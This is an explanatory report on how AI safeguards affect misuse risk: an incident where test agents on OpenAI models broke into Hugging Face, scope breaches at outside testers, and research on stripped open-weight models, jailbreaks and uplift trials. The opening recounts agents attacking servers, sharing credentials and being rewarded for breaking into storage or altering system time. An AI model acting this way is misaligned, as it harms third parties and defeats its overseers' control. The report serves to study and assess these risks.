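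If a hundredfold reduction had applied proportionally to the break-in, seven agents would have attacked instead of 700. Seven could still have done damage, since a single agent found the first usable Hugging Face credentials and later the first way to extract files from the company's servers. But much of the later work depended on hundreds of agents sharing discoveries, so seven agents might have achieved far less than a hundredth of what 700 did.

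OpenAI says the misuse classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, and METR thinks they would likely have blocked many steps of the attack. But leaving them on would have prevented the break-in largely by blocking the hacking that OpenAI wanted to measure.

#### What the models learned in training

The same behaviour had appeared in training on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open, so it tried to attack the shared server to reach them. The note of 12 May came from an agent that needed a missing file about proteins. Both requests were harmless, so a model that refuses harmful requests would still have accepted them.

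OpenAI then discovered that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and also earned a reward.

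OpenAI searched the records of one training run used to produce the main model and found that unauthorised probing of infrastructure increased over the run. Unauthorised communication between agents was about as frequent throughout, but serious instances, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The main model had also trained during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet, so it had a lot of practice at this kind of behaviour by July.

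ExploitGym then gave the agents a strong reason to look for another way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model OpenAI tested, and some were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. The effects of task difficulty and reasoning budget are hard to separate, because agents may work longest on tasks they cannot solve.

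Sol's involvement shows that a model trained for public release could behave this way when OpenAI removed some of its protections. Neither report gives the number of agents that ran on each model, so Sol's 5% share of the agents does not show that it was less inclined to behave this way than the research model.

Containment and human judgement also failed. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential for a shared server, which made it easy for them to communicate. Staff let the test continue after the alert in June, and incident response leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board in early July. OpenAI says its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

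The missing safeguards were therefore one of several causes of the break-in. Training had also taught the models to get around obstacles, and weak containment let them reach other companies. Of the missing protections, instructions to stay in scope and monitoring of the agents' reasoning matter most, because OpenAI could probably have used both without spoiling a test of hacking ability.

#### What outsiders could check

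The independent investigation cannot confirm most of this explanation. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the incidents in May and the attack on its own network on 19 July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

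Two METR employees and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had already cut off access to it. The transcripts were so long that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. METR caught several errors in Sol's analysis and could not rule out that Sol had misled METR.

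OpenAI is the only source for both the hundredfold reduction and the findings about training. The company has an interest in reporting the reduction, because it reassures customers that its products are safer than the models tested. The findings about training are more believable, since they reflect badly on how OpenAI made the model. METR's evidence on the agents' numbers, motives and awareness is the most independent part of the record.

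### Incidents at outside laboratories

In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described two more incidents in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. Both happened at organisations that test models for OpenAI, and the models had reduced safeguards.

The first was at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Starting on 25 July, AISI asked agents to break into three connected networks it had built for the purpose. It turned off the cyber classifiers and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. It considers this omission a possible cause of what followed.

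AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and another company's models for the other 17. In one, Sol registered accounts with outside services and used an access token that the other company's agent had left in public view. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The code targeted software inside the exercise, the setup did not work, and nobody has found evidence that it affected a real system. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

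Turning off the classifiers probably contributed to the episode, but so did the vague instructions. Sol was pursuing the goal AISI had set, and clearer limits on internet use might have kept it within bounds. The episode was far less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, partly because AISI stopped it soon after noticing it.

The second incident was at Irregular, a cybersecurity testing company, which told OpenAI about it on 29 July. Irregular had asked models to find hidden information in a simulated environment and told them that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and they did. One target's invented name also happened to match a real website's address. A model attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used credentials it found to operate the site.

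Irregular found no effects beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still under way when OpenAI reported the incident. The model had carried out its assigned task on the wrong target. It had not escaped from anything or ignored a limit it knew about. Training it better to stay within scope might not have helped, since it had reason to think it was in scope. A properly isolated test would have prevented the harm whatever safeguards the model had.

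## What safeguards change: measured differences between versions

OpenAI had switched off or weakened several protections before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so nobody can say exactly what each would have prevented. The effect of safeguards on misuse is easier to measure, because researchers can give the same harmful requests to protected and unprotected versions of one model and compare the answers.

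A refusal makes a difference only if the model could have given a useful answer, so researchers measure willingness and ability separately. Willingness is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and ability is its score on a dangerous task when it tries. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of how much dangerous help a user would get. The safety gap is this product for the unprotected version minus the product for the released version.

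A small gap between a model's released version and one stripped of safeguards can mean that the model has little dangerous knowledge or that its safeguards block little of it. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of a set of technical questions about weapons. If the released version answers 5% of harmful requests, it scores 0.05 × 0.80, or 4%. A stripped version that answers 90% scores 72%, so the gap is 68 points. Now suppose a weaker model can correctly answer only 30% of the questions, and its released version answers half of harmful requests. It scores 15% as released and 27% if stripping raises its response rate to 90%. The gap is only 12 points, but its released version gives more dangerous help than the first model's does.

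### Five sizes of Llama 3

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures how removing safeguards changes Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The researchers removed the models' refusals in two ways, by retraining and by editing the weights directly, and compared the results with the versions Meta released.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested models' willingness to comply with 283 questions about biological weapons. One language model wrote the questions and another judged whether each reply complied. To test ability, they used the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is relevant to weapons but harmless enough that models rarely refuse to answer. To guard against refusals, they scored whichever of the four options the model rated most probable. A better test would give a model realistic dangerous requests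 and check its replies against experts' answers. They know of no such test and think that publishing one could be a security risk.

| Weights | Biology score as released | Harmful requests answered: released | Retrained | Edited | Gap after retraining | Gap after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 67% | 32 points | 36 points |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 85% | 45 points | 54 points |
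| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 98% | 53 points | 73 points |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 99% | 49 points | 66 points |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | No result | 65 points | No result |

Removing the safeguards changed no biology score in these comparisons by more than one point. As with Llama 2, Meta's safety training had left the models' biology knowledge intact.

The gap between the released and unprotected versions' scores is wider for the largest model than for the smallest, consistent with Dombrowski and colleagues' conclusion that it widens as models grow. But it narrows between 8 billion and 70 billion weights, because the released 70-billion model already answered 18% of the harmful requests. An earlier model of that size answered 39%, and its gap was smaller still. The unprotected score with retraining rose at every step in size, from 33% to 68%. That score matters more than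 the gap for judging the danger of a leak, because the released version's refusals don't restrict someone who has stolen the unprotected one.

The gap grew partly because removing the safeguards worked less well on the smallest models. If every model without safeguards had answered every request, the gap would still have grown from 56 points to 82, so most of the increase seems to reflect greater knowledge.

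The biology scores need some discounting. Guessing alone would earn 25%, and after allowing for lucky guesses, the smallest model knew about 43% of the answers and the largest about 80%. The smallest model has 1 billion weights, can run on a phone and would probably be of little use to a weapons programme, so its uncorrected score of 57% suggests that the questions are not very hard. Dombrowski and colleagues also assume that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. They concede that if it is less accurate, their figures overstate the danger.

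Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed how much the gap depends on the released version. As released, the smallest model, with half a billion weights, answered 74% of the biological questions. Retraining it to comply lowered that to 51% and made it less accurate, so its gap was about −15 points. The gap after editing was about 65 points at both 32 billion and 72 billion weights, so it had stopped growing with size in this family.

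Further training can also remove refusals unintentionally. After training on conversations with only safe answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 86% of the biological questions. A business that customised the model could weaken its refusals in the same way and then offer it to the public. Harmless training rarely had this effect on the newer models in the 2026 study of helpful-only variants. Their refusals may be harder to remove, but the difference could also be due to the two studies' different training data.

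### What stripping costs in ability

A model stripped of its refusals would be less worrying if the process also made it less capable. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, tested this on six open-weight models with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, three of them ordinary chat models and three reasoning models. Halloran made two stripped versions of each, one by retraining and one by direct editing, then tested their harmful and ordinary abilities.

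| Average over the six models | Released | Retrained | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests | 74% | 31% | 32% |
| Helped with requests for cyberattacks | 82% | 87% | 92% |
| Got another model to break its rules | 56% | 53% | 67% |
| Wrote summaries with factual errors | 34% | 76% | 33% |
| Relative loss on seven general tests | None | 13.4% | 2.2% |

The two methods removed about the same share of refusals, but the retrained models made more than twice as many factual errors in summaries. They also got worse at following instructions. The retrained 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on an instruction-following test fell from 79.9% to 30.9%. The edited version of the same model scored 80.3%, and its average score over all seven general tests did not fall.

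Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern with harmless trivia questions. Editing changed the quality of the Llama models' answers by at most two points. Retraining lowered it by 23 points for the 8-billion-parameter model but by only 5 for the 405-billion-parameter one. If large models generally lose this little, a crude method of removing safeguards would weaken a stolen or downloaded frontier model less than these tests of small models suggest.

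Retraining can damage a model's abilities less than it did in Halloran's tests. The recipe used in those tests came from research on slipping harmful examples past a company's checks on training data, and it was not designed to preserve ability. The Jinx version of Qwen3-32B, also made by retraining, kept more of its ability in science and maths.

Stripping also did not always work. One reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, still refused 71% of harmful requests after editing, down from 81%. Two others, both from DeepSeek, refused less than half of them as released, so editing had fewer refusals to remove. The sixth model may have had no safety training. Halloran lists it as "Qwen2.5-14B", Alibaba's name for the base version, while the chat version's name includes "Instruct". It still refused 80.5% of the requests. If it was the base model, that is another sign that refusals can come from pretraining.

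#### Two answers for the same model

Both studies tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but they found very different effects of safety training on its willingness to help with hacking. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the released version answered 1% of their questions about cyberattacks, while in Halloran's test it gave useful help with 98.1% of 1,000 attack requests. With its safeguards edited out, the model complied about 98% of the time in both studies.

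The questions probably account for much of the difference between the two studies' results. Dombrowski and colleagues kept only questions that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe, while Halloran used requests based on a public catalogue of attack techniques, some of which may look like routine security work. The graders also applied different standards, and neither test involved a real attack. A safety gap therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, so a single figure for how safe a release is should be treated with caution.

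Edited models were also better than the originals at writing jailbreaks against other models. Halloran gave each attacking model 200 harmful goals and up to 20 attempts at each. Editing raised Qwen3-4B's success rate against a copy of itself from 41% to 71%. Since editing adds no new knowledge, the original had presumably been refusing to write some of the attacks. A small model without safeguards could therefore help someone get past the trained refusals of a stronger one.

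Halloran found that a further round of ordinary instruction training partly repaired the edited models, cutting their success at such attacks by an average of 37.5% without much effect on their general ability. But only someone who holds the weights can apply this training. A hosting company might use it to repair a model that a customer uploaded, but a criminal would skip it.

### The released version and the stripped one

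A May 2026 investigation by the Financial Times and the AI safety research group Alice found that free software could remove safety training from open-weight models in under ten minutes on an ordinary laptop, according to the law firm Akerman's *Intelligence Alert*.

A laptop can only handle fairly small models, and the largest Llama model was too big for the standard version of FAR.AI's software even on a server with eight data-centre chips. But one person with better hardware can do the work once and upload the result, so everyone else only has to download a different file.

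Safety training in an open-weight model stops people who ask for harmful help on impulse and never look for another model, and it protects ordinary users from answers they did not want. But someone with harmful intentions and a little patience can do nearly as much harm with that model as with a version stripped of its refusals. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore test the model without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

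Models stripped of their safeguards are now common. In May 2026, the American public radio station WYSU reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models (those stripped by editing), up from about 600 in 2024. Research by NCITE, a counterterrorism centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that abliterated models outnumbered those stripped in other ways. By October, according to CBS News, a search for the term returned more than 8,000. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories, also describes growing numbers of modified models.

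These figures count uploads, and the same stripped model may appear several times in different compressed sizes. They include small and obsolete models that wouldn't help anyone do serious harm. The maker of the free software in the Financial Times investigation claims that people have used it to make over 3,500 variants, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. But one person can download many files, and download counts don't measure how the files were used. Many users probably just want a model that will write explicit fiction or stop lecturing them. Still, with this many uploads, a would-be attacker can find a stripped model with an ordinary search.

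Users may be able to bypass an open-weight model's safeguards quickly, even without modifying the model. Mindgard spent a week on Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and got it to produce instructions for bombs, methamphetamine and the nerve agent sarin without changing its weights. CBS does not report that anyone checked whether the instructions would work. The model then helped create a second, less restricted assistant, which gave more detailed answers. A company might detect such a session on its own servers, but someone running Kimi at home could repeat it without Moonshot knowing.

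### Closed models, before and after

Outsiders cannot repeat the Llama experiment on a closed model because they do not have the weights, so they depend on the developer to test both versions and publish the scores. Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies disclosed in early 2025 and found that companies rarely published scores for both versions.

OpenAI came closest to a full comparison, publishing detailed scores for o1 both before and after safeguards. Anthropic reported on its low-refusal versions but not on how well the finished models refused. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported on the finished model's refusals but not on a low-refusal version. It said only that refusals had become more frequent, without giving rates. Meta wrote one sentence on chemical and biological risks for Llama 3.1 and did not make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek published no safety results for V3.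 Government and independent testers mostly had access only to released versions. Access has improved somewhat, as shown by SecureBio's 2026 tests of both helpful-only and safeguarded versions of Astra.

To show why ability and willingness scores both matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four closed models of that period. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability by giving the released models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. The resulting scores are minimum estimates, since a helpful-only version might do better. To measure willingness, they rewrote some of the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a classifier marked as unsafe.

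| Model | Chemistry score | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 45% | 10–15% |

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had about the same knowledge of chemistry, but GPT-4o answered requests for it several times as often. If an unprotected version of each model had answered every request, the gap between the unprotected and released versions would have been about 63 points for o1 and 36 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gap would have been smaller because its safeguards were worse. Theft of either model's weights would have been about equally serious, but testing only the released versions would not have shown this.

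Bowen and colleagues then asked what a company should do with such results. If a chemistry score above 60% is too dangerous, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, and OpenAI can offer o1 through its servers but should guard the weights closely. At that threshold, Claude and Gemini might be safe even with open weights. If anything up to 80% is acceptable, companies can release all four models, although GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a bad sign for later models. The advice depends heavily on the threshold, which the researchers chose for illustration. The willingness figures are also rough because they come from only 39 requests. The uncertainty on GPT-4o's figure is about 16 points either way.

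Current models are far more capable than these four, and the difference between versions can be larger. GPT-5.6 Sol and the less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber differed by more than 90 points on OpenAI's measure of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber also had extra training in hacking, so the gap is not due to safeguards alone. None of these tests measures how much a person gains from the answers, which requires trials with human participants.

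### What a provider can do that weights cannot

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what.

The most detailed public example is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026. It covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The five concerned how viruses spread and evade immunity, bird flu in mammals, orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox), and toxins (two cases). Anthropic banned the accounts, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shared findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate.

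The evidence that the banned users meant harm is weak. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that they were working scientists and that Anthropic said it could not assert they had harmful intent. Anthropic said the cases showed what the models could do but could not prove that anyone would use that ability to make a weapon. It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. Some of the banned users may have been doing legitimate research.

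In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reports that the proposal had links to a military research institute, although it described the researchers as civilians. The user reached Claude through an intermediary service that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused a request, the service passed it to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator came back with new identities.

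In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic had given its 2025 models lighter biology safeguards because tests indicated that they were far from able to help a skilled scientist with dangerous research. Those safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. A provider's protections therefore depend on how accurately it tests its models' capabilities.

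Provider-side safeguards therefore slowed these users and limited which models they could access, but did not reliably keep them out. Anthropic can report only the misuse it found, so the five cases cannot show what share of such work its monitoring catches.

Safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face tried to investigate the July break-in, closed models including Claude Opus wrongly flagged its analysis of the attack as an attempted exploit and blocked it. The company then turned to open-weight models. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging governments not to ban open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

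All of Anthropic's evidence came from models running on servers where it could monitor the traffic, but its disclosure includes cases where some of the activity took place beyond its view. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and the safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that ran offline without Claude. In another case, a user in China who was developing software to plan attacks on air defences ran a second model on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic could ban the user's accounts but could not control the second model.

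## Estimating the extra hazard of a leaked or safeguard-free model

How much harm a model's safety gap leads to depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how likely they were to succeed anyway, and how much damage a success causes. A simple formula combines these for a model that has leaked:

Extra harm per year = attempts per year × (chance of success with this model − chance of success with the best alternative) × damage per success

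For an unrestricted variant that is still inside a company, one would also multiply by the chance that someone steals or misuses it.

### An example with invented numbers

Nobody knows the real values, so every number in this example is invented. Suppose ten groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Each group has a 2% chance of success with the leaked model, 0.4% with the developer's safeguarded service, and 1.2% with the best open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

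| Alternative to the leaked model | Chance of success with the alternative | Extra successes from the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded service | 0.4% | 0.16 a year |
| Best stripped open model, if it never improves | 1.2% | 0.08 a year |
| Best stripped open model, if it catches up over four months | 1.2%, rising to 2% | About 0.013 in total |

The second row is the better estimate because a group that can download the stripped model has no reason to use the safeguarded service. Compared with that service, the leak causes one extra success about every six years. A developer that compared its unprotected model only with its own released version would overstate the harm by a factor of two.

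Open models keep improving while the leaked model stays the same, so its advantage shrinks. If they catch up at a steady rate over four months, the advantage falls from 0.8 percentage points to zero and averages 0.4. At ten attempts a year, about 3.3 attempts would occur in those four months. Raising each one's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points adds about 0.013 expected successes. That is roughly a 1 in 75 chance that the leak causes a successful attempt, and three quarters of that risk falls in the first two months.

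This figure is low because the leak stops adding harm once everyone can get an equally dangerous model for free. Successful attacks are still more common than before the leak, when ten attempts a year, each with a 1.2% chance of success, produced 0.12 successes a year. Once open models have caught up, the rate is 0.2 a year whether or not anything leaked.

The formula also assumes that a leak doesn't change the number of attempts. If news of a powerful unrestricted model increased the number of groups trying from ten to 15, there would be 0.30 successes a year with the leak and 0.12 without it, a difference of 0.18, which is more than twice the 0.08 in the table. If the thief kept the model private, the extra hazard would be smaller, because only the thief's own attempts would count. If the stolen file were a base checkpoint, the 2% chance of success would be too high for long technical tasks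 until the thief had finished training it.

### What novices gained in a real laboratory

The chance of success is hard to measure because researchers cannot ask people to make weapons, so they test people on harmless work that needs similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind.

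In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone in a Massachusetts laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the strongest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with the models did (5.2%), compared with five with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person does not show which group was better equipped.

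The models did seem to help with parts of the work. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The share of people who reached a given step was also higher in the model group for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

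For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Relative to the internet group's 6.6%, that is between about two percentage points worse and nine points better. The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models have a very large effect on novices, but it does not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

The trial could hardly have done more, because so few people finished. When planning it, the researchers had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the central tasks. Experts and practised forecasters expected 12% and 27%. All of them overestimated both what novices could do alone and how much a model would help. Trials of this kind are far too small to detect differences like those in the invented example. To have an 80% chance of telling a 2% success rate from a 1.2% one, a trial would need almost 4,000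 people in each group.

The participants' records suggest that the models helped so little partly because they often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials, errors that novices had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better in the cell task than people who used them less.

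In one way, the trial's comparison makes a leaked model look too useful, because the alternative was the internet alone, and a real attacker could also use an open model with its safeguards removed. But the strongest models have improved a great deal since August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial was also easier than a real project because it supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the separate tasks into a single process.

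### What experts gained from Mythos 5

In 2026, Anthropic ran uplift trials of Mythos 5, a much stronger model, with more skilled people, but only as paper exercises. The company used a helpful-only version made from an earlier snapshot of the model.

In the chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three others had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet group, though the overall gain was moderate. Participants felt that the model made up for expertise they lacked. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result.

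The biology trial had five teams, each with a biologist, a person with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, and the least on acquiring and producing material. Experts found critical gaps in every team's plan. Anthropic describes no comparison group, so the reported uplift is largely the participants' own impression.

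A third exercise used the finished Mythos 5 for a defensive problem, protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in language models. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Nobody did the exercise without the model, so the estimate of the time saved depends on the graders' judgement.

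Mythos 5 also scored 56% on a virology test that includes images, while experts averaged 22%. Such scores are a poor predictor of what a novice can do in a laboratory with a model's help. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for good results on the same test, but their participants gained little from using them.

Together, the trials suggest that people who already know the subject gain the most. Red-teamers found that Mythos 5 performed better the more expertise its user had. They also found that it often identified a flaw in a plan and then carried the plan out anyway, which an expert can catch but a novice probably can't.

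#### The judgement of June 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

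Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The model's main weaknesses were in producing original ideas and in strategic judgement. Anthropic still thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and would probably speed up an expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success.

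A model can stay below a company's threshold and still add substantially to the hazard the formula estimates, because the threshold tests only whether the model can replace an expert, while the formula counts any increase in the chance of success. Anthropic gave no figure for that increase. It could not check in a laboratory whether any of the designs would work, and it was judging its own model against a threshold it had written.

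### What attackers can already download

The best alternative to a leaked model is usually an open-weight model that someone has stripped of its safeguards and perhaps made more capable. Before OpenAI published the weights of its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous the model could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

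The researchers simulated an attacker with skilled staff, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

They compared the results with o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. For biology they used a helpful-only o3, to represent the most anyone could get by tricking the safeguarded service. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1, an existing open model.

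Training gpt-oss for hacking made little difference. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each problem to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level challenges. That many attempts would be practical only in private, such as on a copy of the software.

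Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would give people slightly more biological capability than the models they could already download. The comparison probably overstated the difference, because the other open models did not get the same extra training. But the researchers admit that their training data was limited and that better tools might have raised the scores. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in finding the difference small.

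OpenAI's result was out of date within nine months of the test. Epoch AI combines many tests of general ability into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, gpt-oss scores 140.8 and o3, the closed model OpenAI used for comparison, scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6, so attackers could then download a model with more general ability than o3.

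#### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, with a gap in scores of 8 points. A lag in months depends on how fast the leading models are improving, so the same gap in scores can look like a longer lag. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by roughly 8 points, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

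The lag in hacking is probably longer. Britain's AISI measured it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave models 70 short tasks that each test one skill, and had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measure | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
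|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best available | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking, so open models seemed to be catching up. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

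AISI's results also show that an attacker would face little practical difficulty. Safeguards barely interfered with its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. A full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At these prices, an attacker can afford many attempts with a weaker model, which closes part of the gap between weaker and stronger models on a single attempt.

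The worked example's weakest assumption is that open models catch up evenly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI says that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Tests of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, give a partial answer. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but The Decoder reports that it was still far behind the leading American models and could not manage the hardest stages of writing an exploit.

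If open models took a year to match a leaked model and made no progress until then, the leak in the example would cause 0.08 extra successes, six times the four-month figure. The best estimate for a model that has just made such a jump is probably between these two figures.

### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal-risk analysis compares a model with what people already have. The best-known case for it is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers models that developers publish on purpose, but its reasoning applies equally to a leak.

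"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" argues that a harmful answer from a model proves little by itself. If the same information is on Wikipedia, the model has added almost nothing. If email filters catch fraudulent messages regardless of who wrote them, a model that writes more such messages may not cause much more fraud. The paper proposes that anyone assessing a danger should describe the threat, the existing risk and defences, the evidence of added risk, how easily defenders could respond, and the assumptions behind the assessment.

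Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One of the six was the MIT exercise with Llama 2, which had no group using only the web. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it cannot show that an open model increases it.

They then worked through two cases themselves. For finding flaws in software, they thought open models added little risk, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable added risk, because open image models could be tuned to depict a particular person, amateurs could run them at home, and the images had already harmed people.

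The low estimate for software flaws now looks outdated. In early 2024, the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find flaws automatically. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The estimate also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Theft of a frontier model would remove much of that advantage, so there is reason to worry about leaks even if the 2024 argument holds for published models.

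*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison made on the day of release cannot establish how much harm will follow. It cites DeepSeek-R1, which had stronger reasoning that made misuse more practical and protections that others could weaken through further training. It recommends setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new comparison.

### Why a small average can mislead

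Critics of marginal-risk analysis can accept the subtraction but still think it understates the danger, partly because an average over many abilities hides the few that matter. A closed model might be barely ahead of open ones at writing and mathematics but far ahead at writing exploits, as the results for Kimi K3 suggest. The formula therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of attack. Epoch's four-month average is a reasonable starting point for ordinary fraud but a poor one for a model such as Mythos.

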